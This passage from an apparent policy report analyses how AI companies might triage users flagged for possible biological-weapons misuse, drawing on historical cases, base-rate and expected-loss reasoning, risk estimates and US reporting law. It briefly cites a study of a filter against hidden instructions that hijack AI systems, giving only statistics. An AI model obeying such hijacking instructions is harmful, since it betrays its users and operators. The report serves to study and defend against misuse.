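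Three other people appeared to back Curveball up, with one report each on mobile facilities. One was an asylum seeker who withdrew his story in 2003. Another came to the DIA through an Iraqi exile group, and the CIA and a foreign service soon judged him a fabricator. The DIA issued a warning about him in May 2002 but never recalled his report, so analysts started using it again in July. The public version of the commission's report gives little detail about the third. The October estimate cited "multiple sensitive sources", which hid how much more Curveball had contributed than anyone else. It also called him credible. The word apparently meant only that what he described was technically plausible, but most readers would take it to mean that he was trustworthy.

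A CIA memorandum in December 2002 listed, among the reasons to believe Curveball, that American contractors had replicated his design and that it worked. The arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later concluded that nobody had built even a mock-up and that the evidence consisted only of drawings, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2006). Even a working replica would have shown only that such a facility could exist, not that Iraq had one.

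Analysts explained away evidence against Curveball's account. When satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers had taken, analysts speculated that it was a temporary structure put up to deceive them. A CIA memorandum treated years of fruitless searches as a sign that Iraq had hidden the units well. This kind of reasoning can sustain almost any suspicion, because finding nothing is counted as support for it.

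Some officials had doubts from early on. A US officer who met Curveball in May 2000 thought Curveball was badly hungover and noticed that he spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said he spoke none. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of that service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other evidence. The way his colleagues described their sources had kept him from realising that this was perhaps the most important doubt in the whole case.

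That December, one of his subordinates argued in a heated meeting that nobody had vetted Curveball and that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described. The responsible analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The analyst won, and the written summary played down the objections. The commission found that the criticism became milder as it moved up the hierarchy, and found no evidence that CIA leaders passed the criticism to Colin Powell, the secretary of state, before he presented the claims to the United Nations in February 2003.

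After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. Travel records showed that he had been abroad at the time of a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. By then his claims had also influenced analysts working on chemical weapons, who had become more confident that Iraq was hiding such weapons partly because they believed the reports about biological weapons.

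### A test of independence

Curveball's case suggests that two reports should count as separate only if each would probably have appeared in much the same form without the other. To check this, a reviewer asks how each person learned what they reported and traces each account back to someone who saw or heard it directly. Reports that trace back to the same person count as one source.

In AI cases, seemingly separate pieces of evidence will often share a source. Suppose the company in the invented report warns a competitor, which then bans an account in the same name. The ban may not be a second finding, because the competitor may have acted only on the warning. Similarly, if two classifiers flag the same message, the evidence is still one message. If a DNA company re-examines an old order because the developer called, the order is new evidence but the company's suspicion isn't. The suspicion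 would count as separate evidence if the DNA company had queried the order a month earlier, before hearing from anyone.

The reviewer also has to check what the second source confirms. Confirmation that the named laboratory exists, for example, is almost no evidence of whether the user means harm. This was the objection in the December meeting, where the corroboration concerned buildings rather than the disputed activity inside them.

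Even separate observers can make the same mistake if they start from the same assumption. Many American analysts remembered underestimating Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991 and were determined not to do it again. At an AI company, a team that has just missed a serious case may read every file with that case in mind.

Innocent explanations need the same treatment. The user supplied the grant text, the link to a laboratory's web page and the uploaded letter from a supervisor, so they count as one source of reassurance rather than three. Entering one origin three times will badly distort any calculation that combines evidence, whether that evidence points towards guilt or innocence.

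### The ricin letters of 2013

A case in Mississippi shows what can happen when investigators don't apply this test to an accused person. In April 2013 someone sent letters containing ricin, a plant toxin, to President Barack Obama, Senator Roger Wicker and a local judge. The letters closed with the initials "KC" and used a phrase that Paul Kevin Curtis, an Elvis impersonator from the state, often posted online. Curtis had also spent years publicising his belief in an illegal trade in body parts and writing to politicians about it. The FBI arrested him on 17 April.

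Anyone who had read Curtis's posts could have put the initials, the phrase and the grievance into the letters. So although all three seemed to point to him, they amounted to a single piece of evidence, which fit either Curtis or somebody imitating him.

To tell them apart, the investigators needed evidence that an imitator couldn't have copied, such as traces of the toxin or records of a purchase. They searched Curtis's house, car and computer and found none. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 23 April. The investigators turned to James Everett Dutschke, who had feuded with Curtis. He pleaded guilty the following January, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

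The FBI was right about the danger, since the letters were real and contained the toxin, but it was wrong about who had sent them. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a chat account. A user can open an account in a colleague's name or paste in somebody else's grant application, and the case of Anthropic's resellers shows that the account holder may not be the person typing. Before the company names a likely culprit to the police, it seems reasonable to ask for at least one fact that an impostor couldn't have supplied. If the danger looks urgent, the company can still refer the account and say that it does not know who was using it.

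### The FBI's credibility assessment

A grade such as F3 rates how far to trust a report, not whether the threat could be carried out. To judge that, the FBI uses a *threat credibility assessment*, which covers intent, technical feasibility and operational practicality. The FBI and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, include it in their *Joint Criminal and Epidemiological Investigations Handbook* (2016). An earlier edition, CDC's *Criminal and Epidemiological Investigation Handbook*, has a sample procedure for a local assessment and a list of questions for joint interviews. The FBI (2023) also offers a course on threats to agriculture that teaches joint credibility evaluations to police officers and to state and federal agriculture staff. The evaluations are joint because few detectives, biologists or vets can judge both the biology and the suspect.

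*Intent* is whether the person wants to cause harm and is determined enough to act. A chat log may contain a threat, a grievance or the name of a target, but the person may be writing a thriller. A log that shows no hostile intent is weak evidence of innocence, because people don't have to tell a chatbot why they are asking. A change over several weeks may reveal more than any one message, for example if general questions about a disease give way to questions about a particular workplace.

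*Technical feasibility* is whether the person could obtain or make the agent, and whether it would do what they expect. Logs are most useful for judging this criterion. A user's questions reveal gaps in their knowledge, and their follow-up questions show whether they understood the answers. The log also records the model's answers, including its mistakes. A user who trusted a wrong answer may be further from success than the conversation suggests, which is another reason for a biologist to read the log. But the log can only show what the user knows, not whether they have practical skill, a working incubator or any materials.

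*Operational practicality* is whether the plan would work outside the laboratory. The person has to reach the target at the right time without getting caught or falling ill first. Dates, travel plans and purchases sometimes appear in a conversation, but most of this evidence will come from police work, so an AI company should usually leave this part of the assessment blank and say so.

A low score on one part is not always a reason to close the file. Someone who clearly wants to kill but has an unworkable biological plan may use a knife instead, so the case should still go to the police, though not as a biological threat.

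The analysts who believed Curveball had mostly assessed whether his account was feasible. It was detailed and technically accurate, and they treated that as evidence that he was honest. Technical detail is weaker evidence now than it was in 2002, because a chatbot can supply it to anyone. Correct terminology in a threatening letter or an anonymous tip is no longer a sign that its author has any training.

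None of the three parts covers whether the person used AI, and that question can stay open long after an arrest. In November 2025 the anti-terrorism police of Gujarat, a state in western India, announced the arrest of three men and accused one of them, a doctor, of preparing ricin for an attack. According to Gomez and colleagues, who examined the alleged plot, the accused already had a basic knowledge of toxicology, and AI's involvement remained unconfirmed.

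Investigators in such a case need to find out whether the suspect used a chatbot and whether it gave him any uplift. To check for use, police can look for an account on his phone or ask the companies for records, although the conversations may no longer exist. Uplift is much harder to establish, because even the suspect may not know what he could have done without the chatbot. The police in India did not need to answer either question before they intervened.

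### When the first sign is illness

Some reports begin with sick people and no suspect. Health officials then have to decide whether the outbreak is natural, as nearly all outbreaks are. Roland Grunow and Ernst-Jürgen Finke, two German military scientists, published a scoring tool for making this decision in 2002, after studying an outbreak of tularaemia, a bacterial disease, in Kosovo. It began soon after a war, and some people suspected a deliberate release, but Grunow and Finke judged that it was natural.

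Their tool has eleven criteria. The assessor scores each one from 0 to 3 and multiplies the score by a weight from 1 to 3. Three criteria depend largely on information from outside medicine: whether the political situation makes an attack conceivable (weight 2), whether there is a specific threat (weight 3), and whether any special circumstances point to an artificial release (weight 3). The other eight concern the outbreak itself, such as its location, timing, speed and symptoms. Of these, the agent's concentration in the environment and the way it spreads have a weight of 2, and the other six have a weight of 1.

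The weights add up to 18, so the highest possible score is 3 × 18 = 54. A score of up to 17 means a deliberate release is unlikely, 18 to 35 means it is doubtful, 36 to 50 means it is likely, and 51 or more means it is highly likely.

The three criteria that rely on outside information carry 24 of the 54 points. If nobody suspects the group that caused an outbreak, and the assessor therefore gives zero for all three, the total is at most 30, which is rated "doubtful" however strange the outbreak's medical features are. The tool is therefore poor at raising a new suspicion, though it can confirm one that the police already have.

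Chen, Chughtai and MacIntyre (2019), in *Recalibration of the Grunow–Finke Assessment Tool to Improve Performance in Detecting Unnatural Epidemics*, tested the tool on eleven historical outbreaks, eight unnatural and three natural. The original version identified only three of the eight unnatural outbreaks, a sensitivity of 38 per cent, but raised no false alarms. They then removed some criteria, changed the weights, added a criterion called "special insights" and set a new threshold. After trying 238 models, they had one that classified all eleven outbreaks correctly. It also correctly classified two further outbreaks, one unnatural and one natural.

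The improvement is probably real, but eleven outbreaks are too few to support a figure of 100 per cent. Anyone who tries 238 models on eleven cases has a good chance of finding one that fits by luck, and two extra cases are too few to test it well. The figure for false alarms is weaker still, because it rests on three natural outbreaks. A tool that wrongly flagged one natural outbreak in four would still get all three right about 42 per cent of the time. People who score famous outbreaks also tend to know how they ended, while officials handling a new one do not. The recalibrated tool looks useful as a checklist that prompts a health department to call the police, but its score is not a probability.

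### The Dalles, Oregon

In September and October 1984, 751 people in and around the small town of The Dalles fell ill with salmonella after eating at local restaurants. Nobody died. Health officials found no supplier or water source that could explain the outbreak at ten affected restaurants. Many food handlers were ill, so the officials concluded that the handlers had probably spread the infection.

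A group within a nearby commune of followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had caused the outbreak by deliberately contaminating food. They were testing a plan to keep local voters away from the county elections that November. This became known about a year later, after the commune split and Rajneesh publicly accused his former aides. Investigators then searched the commune's laboratory and found bacteria that matched the outbreak strain.

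The officials had considered sabotage in 1984 and rejected it for several reasons, which Thomas Török and colleagues described in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1997. No one had claimed responsibility, there was no apparent motive, and the investigators knew of no earlier case like it. The lack of a claim would have been good evidence against attackers who wanted publicity, but these attackers wanted to win an election and had reason to keep quiet. The lack of an earlier case was a weak reason to reject sabotage, because the same reasoning would rule out the first attack of any kind.

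The commune had a visible motive, a bitter dispute with the county over land use and political control, and some residents suspected it at the time. In February 1985 a local congressman, James Weaver, accused its members in a speech to the House of Representatives. He had no laboratory evidence, and health officials had no evidence linking anyone to the bacteria. A joint interview, of the kind the FBI and CDC later included in their handbook, might at least have kept the question open.

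The sick food handlers had made the innocent explanation look stronger than it was. Restaurant staff often eat where they work, so many would have fallen ill whether they had caused the outbreak or were among its victims. To tell which, the officials needed to know whether the handlers had become ill before the customers, and few had.

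## How likely a threat must be before it is escalated

The health officials in The Dalles thought sabotage was unlikely, and before 1984 it was, but an unlikely threat can still be worth reporting to the police if reporting it has few downsides and the harm would be great. A reviewer at an AI company faces the same choice with almost every file, and decision theory offers a simple rule for making it.

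### The expected-loss rule

Suppose a company is deciding whether to refer a user to the police. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, and *L* the loss to expect if it is real and nobody intervenes. Let *q* be the chance that the referral prevents that loss, and *C* the full cost of making it. If the company does nothing, the expected loss is p × L. If it refers the user, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − q) × L, but the company and the user also bear C. Referral is the better choice when

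p × L > p × (1 − q) × L + C,

which simplifies to

p × q × L > C.

Dividing both sides by q × L gives a threshold of C / (q × L). The company should refer the user when p is greater than this threshold.

C includes the reviewer's and the police's time, but the largest part is usually the harm to a user who turns out to be innocent. The value of q depends on what the police can do with the report. It is close to zero if they already know about the suspect, or if the company can give them only a false name and a disguised location.

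As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user seems to be planning to poison one person, and L is $10 million, which is near the value US agencies place on a life when assessing safety rules. If q is 50 per cent and C is $50,000, the threshold is 50,000 / (0.5 × 10,000,000), or 1 per cent. Of every hundred people the company refers at exactly that threshold, 99 will be innocent.

Readers who find that outrageous probably think $50,000 is too low a value for the harm a police visit does to an innocent person. If C is $500,000, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. Others may object to the rule itself, since it allows a large enough benefit to others to outweigh harm to an innocent person.

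### Why most flags are false

Applying the rule requires a value for p, which people tend to estimate badly. In a hypothetical example, a service has one billion users, of whom 100 seriously intend biological harm. Its classifier flags 99 per cent of those 100 and only 0.01 per cent of everyone else.

| | Serious intent | No such intent |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 99 | about 100,000 |
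| Flagged, with further evidence | about 50 | about 500 |

The classifier flags about 100,100 accounts, of which 99 are real threats, so a given flag has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. The classifier is excellent, but real threats are so rare that even a tiny error rate among innocent accounts produces far more false flags than true ones.

The *base rate*, the share of examined users who are really engaged in misuse, therefore matters as much as the classifier's accuracy. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) discusses a large platform where about 5 per cent of accounts were abusive in some way, while accounts linked to child sexual abuse were probably orders of magnitude rarer. At a base rate of 5 per cent, about 99.8 per cent of the flags raised by the classifier in the example would be correct. So a company that has tuned its review process on spam may badly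 misjudge how likely a biology flag is to be correct.

People are well known to neglect base rates, and *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) examines this bias among students learning to build classifiers. Using counts of people instead of percentages is a known way to reduce it, so "about 1 flag in 1,000 is real" would be better wording for a reviewer's manual than "99 per cent sensitivity".

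The third row of the table shows how further evidence changes p. Suppose investigators look for a particular sign, such as a purchase that matches the conversation, and that half of the real threats show it but only 0.5 per cent of innocent flagged users do. The sign is then 100 times as common among real threats as among innocent users, a figure called its *likelihood ratio*. About 50 real threats and 500 innocent users show the sign, so p for this group is about 9 per cent. A company that required the sign would miss the other 50 or so real threats.

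The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before any flag, the odds that a user is a real threat are 1 to 10 million. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.0001, or 9,900, which brings the odds to about 1 to 1,010. Multiplying those odds by another 100 gives about 1 to 10.

Multiplying is valid only if the new evidence is independent of the old, in the sense set out in the previous section. If a colleague forwards the same flag, the message would have arrived whether or not the user was dangerous, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Mistaking it for a second flag and multiplying by 9,900 again would raise p from 0.1 per cent to about 91 per cent, and might lead someone to send the police to a student's home because of a forwarded email.

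Real classifiers may do worse than the hypothetical one. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) estimates that most machine-learning systems for detecting network intruders wrongly flag about one in a hundred harmless events, while a rare few flag about one in a thousand. Anthropic's biological and chemical filters are more selective. A recent version flagged 0.05 per cent of the company's live traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier one (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026).

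Those percentages are shares of exchanges, not users. At the lower rate, someone who had 1,000 exchanges would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one flag if flags fell at random. In practice the flags must fall mostly on people who ask about biology, so a single flag on a busy virologist's account is very weak evidence of misuse.

Making the classifier stricter helps only up to a point. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes how demanding a closer match reduces false flags but also misses real targets. If a stricter setting cut the false flags in the example to 10,000 but caught only 70 of the 100 real threats, about 0.7 per cent of flags would be real. That is seven times the earlier share, but the company would miss 30 real threats instead of one.

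### When the possible loss is enormous

The numbers are very different if the feared outcome is an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the non-profit research group GovAI, estimates a lone actor's chances of success at each stage of an attack. Its central estimates for a science or engineering graduate without AI help are a 1 per cent chance of making a known virus in a laboratory and about a 26 per cent chance of then getting past the practical obstacles. A release would have a 20 per cent chance of starting an epidemic, which would kill 2.5 million people on average. Multiplied together, these figures imply about 1,300 expected deaths per serious attempt by such a graduate.

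If each death is valued at $10 million, L is $13 billion. With the same q and C as before, the referral threshold drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 130,000. All 100,100 flags in the example are well above that threshold, and so would be many accounts that made an employee uneasy but that no classifier had flagged.

L has to allow for the fact that most attempts fail. It is easy to overlook this and use the death toll of the epidemic itself, which lowers the threshold to 1 in 250 million. The base rate of 1 in 10 million is above that threshold, so the company would have to refer all of its users. But even the threshold of 1 in 130,000, which already allows for failed attempts, leads the company to refer every flag.

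q falls below 50 per cent when the police receive more referrals than they can investigate. Suppose they can properly investigate 1,000. If 100,100 arrive in no useful order, each has about a 1 per cent chance of getting attention, and q falls to about 0.5 per cent. On average the police would then stop half of one real threat. If the company instead refers only the 550 accounts with further evidence, the police can investigate all of them and would stop about 25 real threats, fifty times as many. Banks that report too many suspicious payments face a similar problem.

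Limited capacity inside the company has the same effect. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a trial of software that looks for malicious computer commands, which produced far more false alarms than its designers expected. The paper still recommends accepting the false alarms and having analysts sift through the results, because a stricter setting could miss real attacks. This is good advice for a company with enough analysts, but without them a real threat may wait in a long queue for weeks.

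Reviewers with a fixed number of hours prevent the most harm if they rank cases by p × q × L divided by the hours each will take. A case worth $100,000 in prevented harm that takes one hour should come before one worth $400,000 that takes ten. The threshold is the point in the ranking where reviewers run out of time, so it changes from week to week. If p for the first unreviewed case is still well above C / (q × L), the company needs more reviewers, and the gap roughly indicates how much it should be willing to pay for them.

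Accuracy figures can hide how much work falls to human reviewers. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a filter against hidden instructions that hijack AI systems. One configuration sent 68.5 per cent of all traffic to a human reviewer, which would be unworkable in most settings. The same run had a false alarm rate of 11.70 or 1.51 per cent and caught 94.77 or 0.80 per cent of attacks, depending on how decisions were counted. A company that publishes only its classifier's error rates omits the most important figure for triage, which is how many cases reach a person.

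Gomez and colleagues describe a related problem with harms that are always occurring somewhere, such as psychological harm to some chatbot users. A trigger for such a harm is either always on, which makes escalation meaningless, or off, which leaves the harm unnoticed. They suggest responding to abnormal changes in the rate of harm instead. For biology, a sudden rise in flags from one group of linked accounts could move those accounts up the queue even if no single flag would.

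### Lower thresholds for cheap steps

Each action has its own threshold, C / (q × L), and referral to the police is the most expensive action a company normally takes. The table below compares it with two cheaper actions for the suspected poisoner, with L at $10 million. The costs and chances are again invented.

| Action | C | q | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the request to a weaker model | $1 | 5% | 1 in 500,000 |
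| Suspend the account until the user proves their identity | $500 | 10% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Refer the user to the police | $50,000 | 50% | 1 in 100 |

With a flag alone, p is about 1 in 1,000, which justifies a suspension but not a referral to the police. With the further evidence, p is about 1 in 11, which justifies the referral too. If the company has already taken the milder steps, q for the referral should count only the additional harm that the referral would prevent.

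Steps that do little harm if the suspicion is wrong are usually reversible. An innocent user can get a suspended account restored by sending proof of identity, but nobody can undo a police search or stop the neighbours talking about it. A reversible step also gives the company time to gather more evidence before deciding whether to take an irreversible one.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a very low threshold for intervention. The company launched Claude Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked and passed to a less capable model, Opus 5. It expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it announced an update that cut the number of queries passed to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests. Requests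 in virology, toxicology and molecular design are still passed on.

When L is enormous and C is small, the expected-loss rule favours acting on nearly everything. That was not absurd here, since most people with a question about their blood test still got a decent answer. But small harms add up over millions of users, and the harm isn't small for a biologist who needs the best model to develop a drug. Anthropic believes that biology and medicine are where AI could do the most good.

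The same logic can apply to the filters. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a classifier that used little compute screened every exchange and passed about 10 per cent to a slower, more accurate one. It was acceptable for the first classifier to be wrong often, because its flags led only to a check by the second, not to a refusal.

Even a seemingly minor step, such as suspending an account, can hinder an investigation. A suspension warns a guilty user that someone is watching, and the operator of the relay platform in Anthropic's first case was back within days of the bans. If a user moves to a competitor, investigators lose sight of the project and the police have less evidence. C for the suspension should include that loss. For a serious suspect, quiet monitoring for a few days may be better than suspension, provided that the model is no longer giving dangerous help.

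### Close, escalate or keep looking

In practice, the reviewer has a third choice, which is to gather more evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald studied when to stop gathering evidence during the Second World War, when the US military wanted to inspect supplies without testing more items than it had to. In his *sequential test*, the inspector multiplies the likelihood ratios of the evidence as it comes in and stops when the product crosses one of two limits.

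Let α be the false alarm rate a reviewer will accept and β the miss rate. The reviewer divides the probability of the evidence under a real threat by its probability under an innocent explanation, and compares the result with an upper limit of approximately (1 − β) / α and a lower limit of approximately β / (1 − α). With α at 1 per cent and β at 5 per cent, the limits are 95 and about 1/20. The reviewer would then escalate once the evidence was 95 times more probable under a real threat, close the file once it was about 20 times more probable under an innocent explanation, and otherwise keep looking.

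Wald's limits control the two error rates but do not depend on the base rate. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the reviewer would still escalate about 1,000 innocent users from the flagged accounts in the example, along with 94 real threats. For rare threats it makes more sense to set the limits on p itself. The reviewer escalates when p rises above C / (q × L), and closes the file when no practical check is likely to raise it that high.

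In the suspected poisoner example, where p is 0.1 per cent after the flag and the referral threshold is 1 per cent, a check is worth up to about $2,200 a file. About 0.55 per cent of flagged accounts will turn out to have the further evidence. Referring one of those prevents an expected loss of about $450,000 at a cost of $50,000, for a net gain of $400,000, and 0.0055 × $400,000 is about $2,200. That would pay for a few days of an analyst's time at most. Spending that much on every flag would cost about $220 million, which is another reason to rank them.

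The calculation is different once p is above the threshold, because waiting now delays a referral that is already justified. Suppose the evidence has raised p to 9 per cent, and another week's work would clear 80 per cent of the innocent users without clearing any real threats. The expected saving is 0.91 × 0.8 × $50,000, or about $36,000. Meanwhile the user may obtain materials or disappear, which lowers q. Each percentage point of q that the company loses costs 0.09 × 0.01 × $10 million, or $9,000. Waiting is worthwhile only if q will fall by less than about four points over the week, and by less still if the investigation is expensive. In general, the company should refer the case at once when

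p × (fall in q) × L + cost of the investigation > expected saving from clearing innocent users.

Wald's inspector didn't have to worry about delay, because a crate of ammunition doesn't change while he samples it. For the epidemic, with L at $13 billion, each lost point of q costs nearly $12 million, so almost any delay that lowers q is too long. If the project is so early that a week makes no difference to q, the company can investigate before referring the case. It can also refer the case and keep investigating, as long as it tells the police which parts it hasn't checked.

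Gomez and colleagues propose that escalating before any harm has occurred is justified if the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable without action, and nobody can see both the route to the harm and the harm itself. The first and third conditions fit the calculation well. A short window means that q is about to fall, and if a developer cannot see what happens outside its own systems, waiting will probably not bring it much new evidence.

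The requirement that harm be highly probable is harder to defend. A 1 per cent chance of an epidemic would not meet it, but is more than a thousand times the threshold calculated above. A company that took the requirement literally would delay escalating nearly every biological report until escalation could no longer help.

### Where the probability could come from

The figure of 100 dangerous users in a billion was invented, and a real company would need some basis for its own, most obviously the record of past attacks. Righetti cites a database with 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and a count of nine deaths in biological terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2019. After examining such cases, he puts the rate of attempts that might have aimed at an epidemic at about two in 30 years.

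The public record is incomplete because the police may not publicise plots they have foiled, and people who give up leave little trace. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it, which is over 30 times the public figure. Attacks also come in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so a decade with few attacks may not predict the next.

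Past attacks also say little about what happens when AI systems make an attack easier. Righetti's method is meant to fill that gap by turning the results of capability evaluations into estimates of risk. It multiplies six quantities:

1. the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
2. the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who would get past practical obstacles, including the police
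4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release starts an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

He estimates each one from case studies, surveys and comparisons with other kinds of violence, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents. An evaluation then changes particular estimates. For example, if a trial found that an AI system enabled an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus, the second quantity would rise from about 1 to 11 per cent for that group.

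He puts the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone actor or a very small group at 0.15 per cent a year without such a system (90 per cent range 0.02 to 1.4). With a system that also helps to plan the attack, and before any new safeguards, his estimate rises to about 1 per cent (0.15 to 13), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Eleven reviewers, six of them subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave median estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent for the same two cases. They had read a draft with his reasoning before they answered, which makes their agreement less impressive. Even so, some of their individual ranges did not overlap.

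These are yearly risks to the whole population, not values of p for a flagged account. They can still help a triage team in two ways, first as a check on the base rate. If Righetti's rates of intent held for everyone in the three educational groups he considers, about 12 people per billion would make a serious attempt each year. That is well below the invented 100, although his figure covers only epidemic viruses, not poisons.

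In these estimates, L also depends on the model. If a graduate's chance of success in the laboratory rises from 1 to 11 per cent, the expected deaths from each serious attempt rise from 1,300 to about 14,300, and the referral threshold falls by the same factor of 11. A company that releases a much more capable model should therefore be quicker to escalate the same suspicious conversation, even if it has no reason to think more of its users are dangerous.

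### Are the numbers too uncertain to use?

Many people who work on biological risk distrust such estimates. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) pointed out that biological data are uncertain and that laboratory work depends on skills nobody has written down, which makes it hard to measure uplift or set credible baselines. Righetti concedes much of this. He notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions from similar models, and that checking a forecast of a very rare event against the past reveals little about how accurate the forecast was. In his reviewers' answers, the range of uncertainty grew from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a factor of a thousand for expected deaths.

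A company can't avoid these numbers by refusing to write them down, because any threshold implies them. Suppose a company refers users only when it thinks a threat is more likely than not. If C is $50,000 and q is 50 per cent, that policy makes sense only if L is about $200,000, a fiftieth of the value placed earlier on one life. To defend the same policy with L at $10 million, the company would have to put the cost of a referral at $2.5 million, and if it believes that, it should have to say so.

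The expected-loss rule uses averages, and a long upper tail raises an average, so uncertainty is not a reason to assume that the risk is small either. If Righetti's range of 0.02 to 1.4 per cent is skewed in the way he assumes for many of his inputs, its average is closer to 0.4 per cent than to 0.15 per cent.

This reply doesn't improve the estimates. A manager may treat 9 per cent as a measurement when it rests on a guess about how many dangerous users there are, and someone who wants to close a file can lower q until the result justifies closing it. A sensible precaution is to vary the doubtful inputs and see whether the decision changes. For the account with further evidence, p is about 1 per cent if there are 10 dangerous users in a billion instead of 100, and about 50 per cent if there are 1,000. The referral threshold for the suspected poisoner was 1 per cent, so the case for calling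 the police ranges from borderline to overwhelming. A flag with no further evidence stays at or below the threshold across this range.

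## Who must be told: legal duties and reporting channels

US federal law does not generally require an AI company to report a user who asks about biological weapons. OpenAI could therefore ban such users without telling the police, and a reviewer's decision to refer one is usually voluntary. According to International Business Times UK, AI companies defend this discretion by saying it lets them deal with threats without disrupting legitimate research.

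### Has Congress closed the gap?

It had not done so by early December 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among the leading proposals in Congress, but found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. The accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September is voluntary and mostly concerns measures such as safety audits.

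NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) stated in September that no federal laws govern AI systems or the companies that develop them. This is slightly overstated, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, though that law does not address weapons.

Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual exploitation must report it to the national clearing house as soon as reasonably possible. For weapons, the nearest equivalent is misprision, the general offence of concealing someone else's felony. Misprision requires an act of concealment, so a company that bans a user and tells no one would probably not commit it.

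Some coverage of the Wall Street Journal's investigation suggested that a specific duty was coming. Newsit, a Greek news site, reported that bipartisan bills would make AI companies report signs that users were seeking information about weapons of mass destruction, but it did not name the bills. A Turkish article about the same investigation, DonanımHaber's *Wall Street Journal*, named the AI Incident Reporting Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, alone or with allies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act is bipartisan, since Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu as its sponsors.

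Two other bipartisan House bills deal with dangerous models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes the FRONTIER Act, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act.

| Bill | What it would require | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers report biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days | Introduced in June 2026 |
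| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies report incidents and keep the means to shut their systems down; Homeland Security may order a shutdown | Introduced in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers report incidents and undergo independent audits; the commerce secretary may suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in summer 2026; 11 bipartisan co-sponsors by November |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency reviews models before release, including for help with biological weapons | Introduced on 10 November 2026; referred to two House committees |

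All four bills are about what an AI system does or could do. A user who asks for a weapon and gets a refusal has not caused a safety incident in any ordinary sense, so Newsit's description probably goes too far. If the model gives dangerous help, the three bills with reporting duties might apply, depending on how each defines an incident. A policy framework from Senator Maria Cantwell comes closer because it would require developers to promptly report failures of critical safeguards, but it is not yet a bill.

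OpenAI has endorsed three more bipartisan bills: the Scale Biology Act, the Web of Biological Data Act and the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act. According to Reuters' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*, the company says they will help prevent AI from accelerating biological threats. Judging by their names, at least two of the bills concern scientific data, not reports about users.

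None of these bills is likely to become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear in late September whether Senate negotiators could even introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the election. Democrats take over both chambers in January, and Republican senator Ted Cruz has said he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

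A federal law could also weaken existing rules. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the final version overrode California's incident rules without replacing them, developers would have fewer reporting duties than they have now.

### What a company may tell the police

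A company that wants to report a user voluntarily has to consider the Stored Communications Act of 1986. One part of the act, Section 2702 of the federal criminal code, restricts when online services may disclose the contents of users' communications to anyone and when they may give customers' records, such as names and payment details, to the government.

The main exception for triage lets the company give the relevant communications and records to a government body if the company believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay.

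The act doesn't define *good faith*. In ordinary terms, the company must honestly believe what it tells the police, even if it turns out to be wrong. It would struggle to claim this if it had ignored obvious evidence against that belief. If the user later sued, the best evidence of good faith would be a short record of what the reviewer knew at the time, such as the grades and reasons described earlier.

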